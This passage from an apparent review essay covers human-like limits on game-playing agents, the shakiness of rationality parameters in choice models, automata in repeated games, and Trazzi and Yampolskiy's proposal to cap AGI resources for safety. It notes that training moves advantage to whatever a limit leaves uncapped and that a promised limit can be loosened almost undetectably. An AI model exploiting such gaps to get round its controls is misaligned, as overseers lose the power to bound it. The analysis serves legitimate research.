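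The delayed agents played against Professor Pro, then ranked 41st in the world. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent without the predictive model lost all six games, while an agent with the model won three out of eight despite training for less than half as many days. A third agent, with the model and a delay of about 233 milliseconds, won two out of seven. Because there were few games and the faster 2017 agent had faced other opponents, the results don't measure exactly how much the delay weakened the agents' play.

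The predictive model also shows that a limit on reaction time needn't limit reasoning. The delay was meant to remove an unfair advantage, but it led the researchers to build an agent that predicts further ahead. The model added so much computation to each decision that, with a slightly longer delay, the program couldn't keep up with the game.

The agents in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) matched human reaction time more closely. They played the game Blade & Soul with an average delay of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. They won 21 of their 34 games against professionals, or 62%.

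All the agents had the same delay, but their results depended on their style. Oh and colleagues trained one to attack, one to defend and one to do some of each. The aggressive agent won 11 games and lost one, the balanced agent won five and lost seven, and the defensive agent won five and lost five. In interviews, the players said they needed short breaks between fights and the aggressive agent never gave them one. The delay gave the agents human reaction times, but they had no similar limit on their endurance.

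### The same screen and the same buttons

Even with a human reaction time, a program can have an advantage if it takes in more information at once. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes this criticism of OpenAI Five, a team of programs that beat the world champions at the battle game Dota 2 in April 2019. The programs reacted in 200 milliseconds, which is similar to a human reaction time. But they constantly received the remaining health and attack strength of every visible unit, while a human player would have to click on each unit to see them. Critics pointed to well-timed actions, such as interrupting an opponent's spell, that seemed impossible for people.

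Programs that play Honor of Kings, another team battle game, have the same game information and controls as people. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) worried that these programs could still be poor teammates, because a program trained only to win may dominate the game and leave its human partner with little to do. They retrained their agents to help the partner reach her own goals, such as collecting more resources. They credited the agents only for improvements over what the partner would have achieved with the original agents.

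Gao and colleagues tested this with 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. The new agents helped the less skilled players perform closer to the level of the more skilled ones, and most participants thought the agents made the game more enjoyable. The agents already had the same information and controls as people, so the improvement came from changing what they were trying to achieve.

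### What should the limits achieve?

Korzekwa argues that everyone already knows computers can be faster than people, so a contest is more informative if it tests whether computers make better decisions. Such a test doesn't require matching human speed exactly. He suggests that a program could reasonably be limited to the lowest peak speed that any winning professional reached in combat, since people can evidently win at that speed. In his recordings, that limit would be 215 actions per minute, well below the highest speed people reach.

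One objection to speed limits is that they miss the point of the research. Canaan and colleagues cite a writer named Huang, who defended the January 2019 version of AlphaStar. Huang argued that DeepMind wanted methods for solving complex real-world problems, so it was good that the program found a strategy that made the most of its strengths. A program that sends out ambulances, for example, shouldn't wait a quarter of a second to be fair to human dispatchers.

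A limit can also be useful because it makes play more interesting. Blizzard designed StarCraft for people with limited speed, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that removing this limit changes the game. Firoiu and colleagues hoped that human constraints would lead agents to more interesting and relatable strategies. For this purpose, a cap needs to be tight enough to make strategy matter, but it doesn't need to match any particular person. AlphaStar's agents performed worse under looser caps, which gives this view some support.

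Canaan and colleagues doubt that limits can ever make a contest between people and programs completely fair. They argue that a program comparable to people in every respect would have to be human, or very close to it, in body, mind and social setting. They are probably right that nobody can match every respect, but matching one can still answer a narrower question. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their agents' accuracy and found that aim alone didn't explain why the agents won.

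### Where the advantage goes

When a limit removes one advantage, training tends to make a program rely more on those that remain. AlphaStar had a modest average speed but acted quickly in battle, and the aggressive Blade & Soul agent reacted at human speed but never needed a rest. This can happen without any intention to get round the rules, because training strengthens whatever wins games.

A designer therefore has to find the aspects of performance that have no limit before the program learns to exploit them in training, and they may be hard to see in the human data. MaNa's average speed was accurate, but it didn't show that people can't save up their speed for later. A useful check is to impair each of the program's advantages in turn, as Jaderberg and colleagues did, and retrain it each time so that it can find a substitute.

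All these programs still had much more practice than human players. The AlphaStar agents of January 2019 had trained for the equivalent of up to 200 years of play, and the Blade & Soul agents for the equivalent of four years in two weeks. Extra practice can also make limits on reasoning less effective, including those proposed for safety. An agent limited to two planning steps but allowed to practise for centuries may immediately recognise a good move that a person would need ten steps to find.

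## How arbitrary are the parameter values?

A cap on actions per minute at least has a unit that people and programs share, even if they count actions differently, whereas the rationality parameter β has none. Its value depends on how a modeller measures rewards and lists the options, on assumptions that choice data may be unable to test, and on the task that people were doing. An engineer who copies a published β without these details could build an agent that is far more or less rational than the people in the experiment.

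### Cents, dollars and points

In the choice formula, β multiplies utility, so its value depends on the unit utility is measured in. Suppose an experimenter finds that people's β is 0.05 when money is counted in cents. If one of two actions pays 20 cents more, β times the difference is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and people take the better action 73% of the time. The same people have a β of 5 when money is counted in dollars. A program that counts its rewards in cents will almost never make a mistake if an engineer gives it the β of 5, and one that counts in dollars will choose almost at random if she gives it the β of 0.05.

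Published estimates can have unusual units. *Doing statistical game theory*, a programming tutorial that reworks early examples of quantal response equilibrium, mentions that McKelvey and Palfrey converted payoffs into 1982 US cents. Their estimates of λ, the name for β in these models, are therefore rates per 1982 cent. Points in a game have no set value in cents, so anyone applying these estimates to a program that earns points has to choose one, and that choice determines how rational the program will be.

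Converting units also assumes that people respond to an extra dollar in the same way whatever the stakes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) doubt this in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, pointing out that people rarely make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies but often make one in a decision about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred. A power rule, which makes the chance of each action proportional to its payoff raised to some power, fitted those choices better than the exponential formula.

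With a power of 1, the power rule predicts that a person picks $2 over $1 two thirds of the time, and $200 over $100 equally often. The exponential formula with a β of 0.69 per dollar gives the same prediction for the small sums but predicts near certainty for the large ones. Adding $10 to both small payoffs, so that the choice is between $12 and $11, lowers the power rule's prediction to 52% but leaves the exponential formula's at 67%. A designer who switches to the power rule therefore no longer has to choose a unit of money, but has to decide what counts as earning nothing.

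### Counting the same option twice

As in the three-action example, listing copies of an option under a uniform default makes an agent choose it more often. If phone and email are equally good ways for a program to answer a customer, listing two identical email accounts raises email's share from half to two thirds. This distortion appears only when some options have more copies than others, which can easily happen if the list of options follows from how somebody wrote the software.

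The same problem affects estimates from human data. Suppose people choose the better of two actions 73% of the time when that action is worth 1 more than the other, which gives a β of 1. The experimenter then shows the worse action as two separate buttons. If people ignore the duplication and still choose the better action 73% of the time, a model that treats the three buttons as equally likely by default needs a β of 1.69 to fit their choices. With ten buttons for the worse action, it needs a β of 3.3, which would make the people seem about three times as rational as before.

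Veszteg (2012), in *On mu from the logistic quantal-response equilibrium*, found that estimates of the error parameter in these models change with the set of available strategies, even when the strategies change in ways a game theorist would consider unimportant. He recommends correcting the estimate afterwards when comparing games, and warns that adjusting the data beforehand can introduce bias.

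### Several models, the same choices

A parameter is identified if unlimited data could determine its value. Suppose again that people choose the better of two actions 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other. At least three versions of the KL formula fit this rate exactly.

| Default chance of the better action | β | Predicted share now | Predicted share if the stakes double |
|---|---|---|---|
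| 73% | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 27% | 2 | 73% | 95% |

These people may have a good habit and do no thinking at all, or they may have a bad habit and think hard to overcome it. Watching them make the same choice a million times wouldn't help to decide between the models, but doubling the stakes would, provided their habits stayed the same.

All three models use the same formula. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) examines what happens when a modeller can also choose the formula. A quantal response model adds a random error to the payoff of each action, and the player takes the action with the highest total. The usual assumption is that these errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that a modeller who drops either half of this assumption can reproduce any behaviour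 in any game by choosing suitable errors, as long as every action has some chance of being played.

Goeree and colleagues show how this works with two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose people choose the worse option 90% of the time, which doesn't look like an attempt to do well. The modeller gives the better option no error. The worse option gets an error of +2 with a probability of 90% and −18 with a probability of 10%, which averages to zero. The worse option then seems to be worth 3 in 90% of cases, so the player picks it 90% of the time and the model fits perfectly.

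The modeller can get the same result with two errors that have the same distribution. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, but the worse option's error is 2 higher than the other's, wrapping around from 10 to −10. It wraps around a tenth of the time, so people again choose the worse option 90% of the time.

A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for the theory, however often people played, unless the modeller restricted the errors first. Haile and colleagues point out that the usual exponential formula can exclude most patterns of behaviour when players have three or more actions, but may exclude very little in a symmetric game with two. They advise researchers to work out what behaviour a model could have fitted before treating a good fit as a success.

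### Conditions instead of a formula

In reply, Goeree and colleagues argued that the theory needs only a few sensible conditions. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and that chance must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must become more likely when its own payoff rises and the others stay the same, and actions with higher payoffs must be more likely than those with lower ones. They call a quantal response equilibrium "regular" if it meets these conditions.

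One test of the idea uses a game in which one player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. The first player wins 9 for up and left, wins 1 for down and right, and otherwise loses 1. The second player loses 1 whenever the first wins, and otherwise wins 1. In any regular equilibrium, the first player must choose up at least half the time, and the second must choose left between a sixth and a half of the time. These limits allow a sixth of all possible combinations of the two probabilities. The conditions also imply that the first player chooses up more often if the prize of 9 increases. Experiments have found this effect, while the Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

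The conditions are open to doubt. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a player is very unsure about the value of the worst one but not about the others. If the error for the worst option has a variance of 10, the player chooses it about a quarter of the time and almost never chooses the middle one. Goeree and colleagues say the player would choose the worst option about half the time, which would require a much larger variance. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

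Their reply makes the theory testable, but it doesn't identify β. If the modeller can set each player's error rate separately, any behaviour in the permitted region fits. For example, if the first player goes up three quarters of the time and the second goes left a third of the time, the exponential formula fits with a β of 0.55 for one and 0.69 for the other. Normally distributed errors would fit just as well, with different values. Friedman and Goncalves (2023) later developed tests of quantal response equilibrium that don't assume a particular formula for the errors, and applied them to data from a compromise game experiment. Such tests can show that a theory is wrong without giving an engineer a parameter value to use.

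### When nobody knows what the agent wants

Experimenters usually know the payoffs because they provide them, but researchers who study people outside the laboratory have to infer what those people want as well as how they think. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, analysed an agent that acquires information about the world, at a cost, before it acts. They assumed that an observer knows the agent's exact information costs but not what the agent values.

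They proved that knowing the agent's cost of information is almost useless for predicting what it will choose from a single menu. For any pattern of choices the agent could produce, some set of utilities makes that pattern, or one arbitrarily close to it, optimal. The cost of information rules out patterns the agent couldn't produce, but it yields no other prediction that a finite amount of data could refute.

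The KL formula has a similar property. For any β above zero and any choice probabilities *p*, an agent with utilities log[p(a)/q(a)]/β will choose with exactly those probabilities. A modeller who is free to choose the utilities can therefore fit the same choices with any positive β.

Predictions become possible when the menu changes. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, for a class of smooth cost functions, the agent's choices from a full menu often determine its choices from every smaller one. Suppose, for example, that a renter with equal defaults would choose among three flats 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If someone else takes the third flat, the KL formula predicts that she will choose the first 62.5% of the time. A housing office could check this in its records, but the result wouldn't help to choose β, because the prediction is the same for every β.

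### From one game to the next

Even a well-measured value may apply only to the task where it was measured. Haile and colleagues note that most studies of quantal response estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment. When researchers have kept the distribution of errors fixed, the results have been mixed. A fixed distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people each claim a sum of money and the lower claim earns a bonus. But a formal test in auctions rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed.

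Some of the variation follows a pattern. Several researchers suggest that the errors grow with the size of the payoffs, which would support the power rule. Others report that the best-fitting value changes as players gain experience, so λ may not be constant even within one game. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that one value couldn't describe both players in asymmetric games where each player has two actions, and proposed a separate value for each player.

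In level-k models, the number of steps a person reasons may not carry over from one kind of game to another either, even though it isn't measured in money. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, had the same people play two families of games and found no correlation between a person's level in one family and her level in the other. If Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family, this didn't predict which of them would reason more deeply in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict people's levels.

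These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each person has a fixed number of reasoning steps that an engineer could copy. One explanation is that people adjust their reasoning to the situation. Zhao (2020), in *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, gave people extra mental work while they played and varied what they believed about their opponents. Their levels of reasoning changed systematically, and for the more able participants the changes mostly matched a theory of costly reasoning. Practice may also matter. *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games* classified the rules people followed when they first played a game and after they had learned about past behaviour. It found no evidence that people who were sophisticated at first were also sophisticated later.

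An average over many people may be steadier than any one person's level, but the averages that Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated also varied widely between games. A simulation of a crowd could use a value from the range of those averages, whereas a program meant to stand in for Ann would need data from Ann on a similar task.

### Limits chosen by design

Many researchers set these parameters without using human measurements. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, studied groups of simulated agents that search for good solutions to mathematical problems. To represent bounded rationality, they limited how far an agent could search at each step to 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of each variable's range in either direction. They chose these values to cover a wide span and didn't claim that they describe how people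 search.

Their results show why such a choice can matter. In groups of eight, they compared specialists, who couldn't interpret each other's actions, with generalists, who could interpret everyone's. A score of 1 was perfect.

| Search range per step | Specialists' score | Generalists' score | Average steps taken (specialists, generalists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11, 14 |
| ±1% | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76, 59 |
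| ±0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97, 91 |

They might have recommended specialists if they had tested only the 10% limit, and generalists if they had tested only 0.1%. They suggest that a short search covers a smooth part of the search space, where information about other agents points towards better solutions, while a longer search covers rougher parts, where each extra agent adds variables that make the space harder to explore. The last row is also affected by the arbitrary choice to stop every run after 100 steps. With the tightest limit, many groups were still improving at that point or had only just finished.

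The results also depend on how the agents search. Two other optimisation methods gave similar patterns, but agents that tried single random points showed a weaker effect at the tight limit and the opposite effect at the loose one. So a conclusion that holds for every search range might still fail for agents that search differently.

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave language model agents a word limit. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel grid in a shared picture and had no assigned goal. Without a limit, the agents drew elaborate, separate designs. Auber then told them to copy a neighbour if they couldn't describe the shapes emerging in the whole picture within a set number of words. The designs became simpler and began to merge.

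Auber limited the number of words because people can't hold a very complicated picture in mind, but he calls the number itself arbitrary and says he found it by trial and error. The sessions he illustrates also differ in size, with 25 agents before the limit was introduced and nine after, so the limit may not explain the whole change. He later replaced it with a score for how unexpectedly simple the picture was to describe, which is easier to justify in theory but isn't based on measurements of people either.

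Meluso and colleagues ask how to organise artificial agents, and Auber asks whether a hierarchy emerges among them. Neither question requires parameter values measured in humans. A problem arises when someone treats such a limit as human because its designer called it bounded rationality. Someone could make the same mistake with the constants that Wu and Sims used to predict reaction times with MI-SARSA.

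### Calibrating a simulated market

*Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) shows how a designer can use human data to choose parameter values. Evans and Ganesh wanted simulated traders and firms that behave like people. Their agents learn to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, so an agent with a penalty of zero is fully rational.

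One of the experiments had 30 students play retailers. In each round, two retailers shared a supply of 90 units, though each wanted 50. The supplier divided the units in proportion to their requests, which were capped at 100. A rational retailer always requests 100, because a retailer who requests 70 while her rival requests 100 gets only 37 units. Most people requested between 60 and 80.

The calibration went as follows.

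1. Evans and Ganesh gave every action the same default probability.
2. They gave each agent its own penalty, drawn from a normal distribution, and replaced any negative draw with zero. This left two values to choose, the average penalty and the spread.
3. They tried seven averages from 0 to 10, each with six spreads from zero up to the size of the average. A single neural network learned to play with any penalty in the distribution.
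4. They split the human data in half, chose the pair of values that best matched one half, and measured the error on the other half. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the whole procedure with five different splits.

They did the same with three other datasets. In two, competing firms decided how much to produce, and in the third, people forecast a price that depended on everyone's forecasts. The errors below are for the half of the data not used for calibration.

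| Experiment | Participants | Fully rational play | Standard learning agents | Calibrated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers sharing a supply | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two competing firms | 64 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three competing firms | 66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Forecasting a price | 36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The calibrated agents were much closer to people in three of the four cases. Neither the best average penalty nor the best spread was ever zero. Testing on the other half of the data rules out that the improvement came only from fitting two adjustable values to noise. But that half came from the same experiment, with the same rules and payoffs, and Evans and Ganesh didn't test whether values chosen in the retailers' game also predict how the firms behave. The table also leaves out simpler models of human error, such as one with the same penalty for everyone, so it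 doesn't show how much the variation between agents contributed.

The parameter values would be hard to reuse because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. In equilibrium, each of the two competing firms earns 16 per round, while a perfect price forecast earns 1,300. Unless a modeller rescales the rewards, a penalty of 1 per nat is about 6% of a firm's profit but less than 0.1% of the forecaster's reward. The default policy also depends on the rules. The firms could produce any whole number of units from 8 to 32, so an agent that chose at random would produce 20 on average, which is also the equilibrium for two firms. If the rules had allowed anything from 0 to 60, the average would have been 30.

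Evans and Ganesh also found peaks in the human choices at 15 and 25 units, which profit couldn't explain. People seem to like round numbers, and when Evans and Ganesh raised the default probability of those numbers, the model reproduced all the peaks. They left this version out of the comparison because they had thought of it only after seeing the data. They were right to do so, because a default chosen to match the data can explain almost anything.

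### Distributions and ranges

Drawing each agent's penalty from a distribution can improve predictions when the stakes change, as well as fit the data more closely. Suppose half of a population always takes the better of two actions and the other half chooses at random. Together they take the better action 75% of the time. If that action is worth 1 more than the other, a single β of 1.1 fits this rate. If the stakes double, a model with this β predicts 90%, but the population stays at 75%.

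The shape of the distribution is also an assumption. When the standard deviation in Evans and Ganesh's model equals the mean, about 16% of draws from the normal distribution fall below zero. The model makes these agents perfectly rational, whether or not anyone in the experiment was. A modeller who has only the group's combined choices also can't easily tell whether people differ from one another or are similar but individually inconsistent. Repeated choices by each person would help separate the two.

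The designer can instead run a sensitivity sweep, repeating the simulation with many values and recording how the conclusion changes, as Meluso and colleagues did with their search ranges. A sweep can't identify which value best describes people, but it shows whether the conclusion depends on that value. It works only if it covers the relevant parameter values and varies the parameters together. In the earlier example with three models, changing β while keeping the default at 50% would miss two of the models that fit the data.

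A sweep can find the set of parameter values for which a conclusion holds. Suppose a designer wants to know whether people will choose the better action more than 80% of the time once the stakes double. Among the combinations of default and β that fit the original 73%, this is true whenever β is above 0.39. She therefore needs good evidence that β is above 0.39, but doesn't need its exact value.

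Some conclusions don't require choosing a value of β. In Goeree and colleagues' game, the first player goes up at least half the time under every rule that meets their conditions, whatever the error rate. A designer who can rely on such a result avoids most of the arbitrary choices. However, these results are usually less precise. This one might be enough to show which way people will err, but a programmer couldn't use it to work out how often a simulated player should go up.

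## How do limits on reasoning change play between agents?

An agent that decides alone gains nothing from a limit on its reasoning, apart from what it saves on processing. In a game, a limit also changes what the other players expect, so it can help or harm the agent depending on how they respond. If a shop's sales program can't offer discounts, customers soon stop haggling with it. If the program gives in to anyone who asks four times, customers will learn to keep asking.

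### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the players know they will play three rounds. In the last round, cooperating can't affect later play, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second round can change that, so they defect there too, and then in the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, gives the same result for 100 rounds. Players with unlimited reasoning therefore earn 0, although cooperating in all three rounds would have earned them 6 each.

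Suppose each player must use a finite automaton, a very simple model of a program. It has a fixed number of states, each assigned an action, and a rule that determines the next state based on the current state and the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, however long the game is.

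An automaton needs more states to defect only in the last round. Against a partner who has cooperated so far, it receives the same input after every round. In a three-round game, if it were in the same state in rounds one and two, it would stay in that state in round three and cooperate again. It therefore needs a separate state for each round, so a three-round game requires three states and a 100-round game requires 100.

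| Moves against tit-for-tat | Score | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 7 | 3 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 5 | 2 |
| Defect, defect, defect | 3 | 1 |

Only one sequence of moves earns a payoff above 6, and it needs a machine with three states. If neither player's machine can have more than two, a pair of tit-for-tat players is an equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout. Both players are still maximising their payoffs, but neither has a machine that can count to the last round.

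### How tight does the cap have to be?

Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact bounds. For any positive whole number *k*, if the game has enough rounds, *T*, and both players' caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium has an average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation. The players choose their machines partly at random in this equilibrium. With *k* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the caps could be anywhere from ten states to a billion, if 1,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply. The equilibria become the same as those of unlimited players only when the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game.

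The type of limit can vary too. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) lets one player use a perceptron, a simple neural network, and still finds an equilibrium with cooperation in almost every round if the machines are limited enough. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rosenschein likewise reports that a minimal bound on the players' computation is enough to allow cooperation.

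None of these results uses human data. They show that some limit matters, but Neyman's result holds for such a wide range of caps that measuring people's limits would add little. The results are also a doubtful explanation of why people cooperate in such games, since most people can keep count of ten rounds. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains the same behaviour without limited reasoning. Its players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour, which can make it worthwhile to cooperate for a time.

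### Charging for states

A hard cap on processing and a penalty for it often lead to the same behaviour when an agent decides alone, but they can lead to opposite results in a game. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) let players use automata of any finite size but penalised each state slightly. The penalty was so small that players considered it only when choosing between automata with equal payoffs.

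When two tit-for-tat machines meet, they cooperate forever and never enter the state for defecting. Each player can simplify its machine slightly by removing that state. But this also removes the threat of retaliation that supported cooperation, so the other player can gain by defecting. Rubinstein proved that full cooperation can't be a solution of this game. Apart from constant defection, the players can get only 2 points per round between them, half the total from cooperating. They might do so by taking turns to defect.

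Rubinstein's game has no last round, so the penalty is not its only difference from Neyman's. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* offers a closer comparison because it simulated evolution among automata in the finite game. The automata defected frequently at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised large automata, but survived when it penalised frequent switching between states. A designer who replaces a cap with a penalty may therefore change whether agents cooperate, depending on what it penalises.

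### What a stronger opponent can gain

The cooperation in the three-round game is easy to break. If one designer secretly gives her agent a third state, it can defect in the last round and earn 7, while its tit-for-tat partner earns 3. The other designer has the same reason to add a state, so the designers themselves face a prisoner's dilemma. If both do, backward induction applies, because an automaton with three states can carry out any sequence of three moves, and both agents earn 0.

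In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's computer simulation to its restricted set of strategies. In his own simulations of the finitely repeated game, partial cooperation could last for a long time before defectors exploited and eliminated the cooperators.

In other games, being slightly larger doesn't help a machine. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An automaton that ignores its opponent must repeat itself once it runs out of new states, so an opponent that learned the pattern could win every round. But Neyman describes a theorem by Ben-Porath that, in long games of this kind, the larger machine benefits from its size only if it is exponentially larger. Against a machine with 50 states, an opponent might need something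 like 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵.

The smaller player gets this protection by choosing a repeating sequence at random before the game, which leaves the opponent too many possibilities to cover. If the smaller player always used the same sequence, or if the opponent could read its code, an opponent with just 50 states could beat it every time. An agent that copies one fixed human shortcut might have the same weakness.

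### Poachers with short memories

*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) compares limited automata with people. In the game, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. The poacher earns 1 point for catching a rhino, loses 1 if the ranger is at the same site, and otherwise earns 0. Both know the chance of a rhino at each site.

With four sites, the payoffs imply that a poacher in equilibrium goes most often to the poorest site, because the ranger concentrates on the richer ones. People often use probability matching instead, visiting each site in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino there.

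| Chance of a rhino at the site | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by a poacher in equilibrium | 31% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| Visits under probability matching | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Liu and Halpern model the poacher as an automaton that remembers up to *M* of the ranger's visits and goes to the site with the highest expected payoff according to that record. Once its memory is full, each new visit replaces a randomly chosen old one. With *M* = 1,000, the poacher played close to equilibrium. With *M* = 10, it came much closer to probability matching, although it still chose the best site according to its record. A small record fluctuates, so some sites look less guarded than they are. When two sites look equally neglected, the poacher goes to the one with more rhinos.

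Liu and Halpern then had 94 people play the poacher online, in two games of 100 rounds each, against an automaton as ranger. Most people matched probabilities. An automaton with *M* = 2 that gave double weight to being caught came closest to the players' overall pattern. For a more strategic group, the best fit was *M* = 10 without the extra weight. Liu and Halpern picked these sizes to fit the players' choices and didn't test how many visits people could recall. The study supports the idea that limited memory can produce probability matching, but it doesn't show that people remember two visits.

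The fit is also much worse for behavior from one round to the next. Liu and Halpern recorded how often a poacher returned to the site it had just visited.

| | Returned after being caught | Returned after catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 49% |
| Automaton, *M* = 2, double weight on being caught | 0% | 87% |
| Automaton, *M* = 10, no extra weight | 43% | 92% |

Like people, both automata were more likely to return to the same place after a success, but they were far more persistent. A ranger trained against them would learn to wait where the last rhino was poached, which would work less well against people.

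The shortcuts could also raise the poacher's earnings. When both sides had long memories, the poacher averaged 0.098 points per round, about the same as under equilibrium play. When the poacher also gave double weight to being caught, its average rose to 0.165. A ranger with a long memory tends to return to a site that has worked, so a poacher who avoids that site escapes. When the ranger followed a fixed strategy, all the poachers did about equally well. The extra earnings came from the ranger's predictability, and a better ranger would remove them.

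### Staying close to people in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They all move at once, and a player usually needs support from others to advance. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. A program that plays very well against copies of itself may do badly with people because it relies on conventions they don't follow.

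Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a program to imitate recorded human games and used it as the default policy for a search. The search maximised reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from this policy, so a high λ means more human-like moves. (In quantal response models, λ works the other way round.)

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitator. With λ = 0.001, which tied it only weakly to human behaviour, it outscored search without any penalty by about 5% and predicted human moves about 6% better.

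In chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that adding search to Maia made it worse at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues used the same method to keep the search closer to Maia's own predictions, and accuracy for players rated 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated 1100, it rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%, and it fell to 47.4% when they let the search move too far from Maia's predictions. The earlier loss probably came from letting the search stray too far from human play rather than from search itself.

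Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into training as well, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. They entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, along with BRBot, a program that had learned the best reply to a human imitator, and DORA, which had learned entirely from playing itself. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program, so an equal share of the points would be 14%.

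| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's result is easier to interpret, because the same method had reached superhuman level in a two-player version of the game. DORA had no human limit, which seems to have been a handicap when it played with people.

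Of the game results described here, these use human data most directly to restrict an agent. But the data determined only the default policy. The researchers chose λ, which sets how strongly the agent is held to that policy, rather than estimating it from how far real players depart from typical play.

Bakhtin and colleagues also let Diplodocus depart further from human play than the players it modeled. When it planned a move, it assumed that everyone's λ might be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chose its own move with λ = 0.0001, the loosest setting in that range. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the best reply to human-like players needn't be human-like, and that the other players don't know the agent's true λ. This was reasonable for a team that wanted to win. But any designer who has promised to keep an agent close to human play will have the same reason to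 loosen the limit, and opponents would find the change hard to detect from a few games.

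## Does holding an agent to human resources cap its abilities?

Most of the designers described so far wanted a fair opponent or a good model of people. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose human limits for safety. They argue that without deliberate limits, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could handle most intellectual tasks people can, could become far more capable than people, who might then lose control of it. They would give it no more memory, speed or computation than a person has, and add some human biases, to keep it at or below the level of an average person. This works only if an agent with a person's resources has at most a person's abilities, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

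### The proposed limits

A shorter version, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, repeats most of the figures.

| Resource | Estimate for people | Limit for the AI | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Up to 10¹⁵ bits | 10⁷ bits suggested, more than 10 Gb "unsafe" | A remark by Alan Turing, and the size of Wikipedia |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 chunks | Two or three pointers to stored chunks | Loosely, memory experiments |
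| Time to process a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | An added delay that depends on the content | Vision experiments |
| Computation | At most 10¹⁷ operations per second | No more than a person's | An estimate based on the brain's connections |

The estimate of human storage capacity comes from counting connections between neurons. About 100 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each make 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that each connection stores one bit. They acknowledge that neuroscientists don't know exactly how connections encode information.

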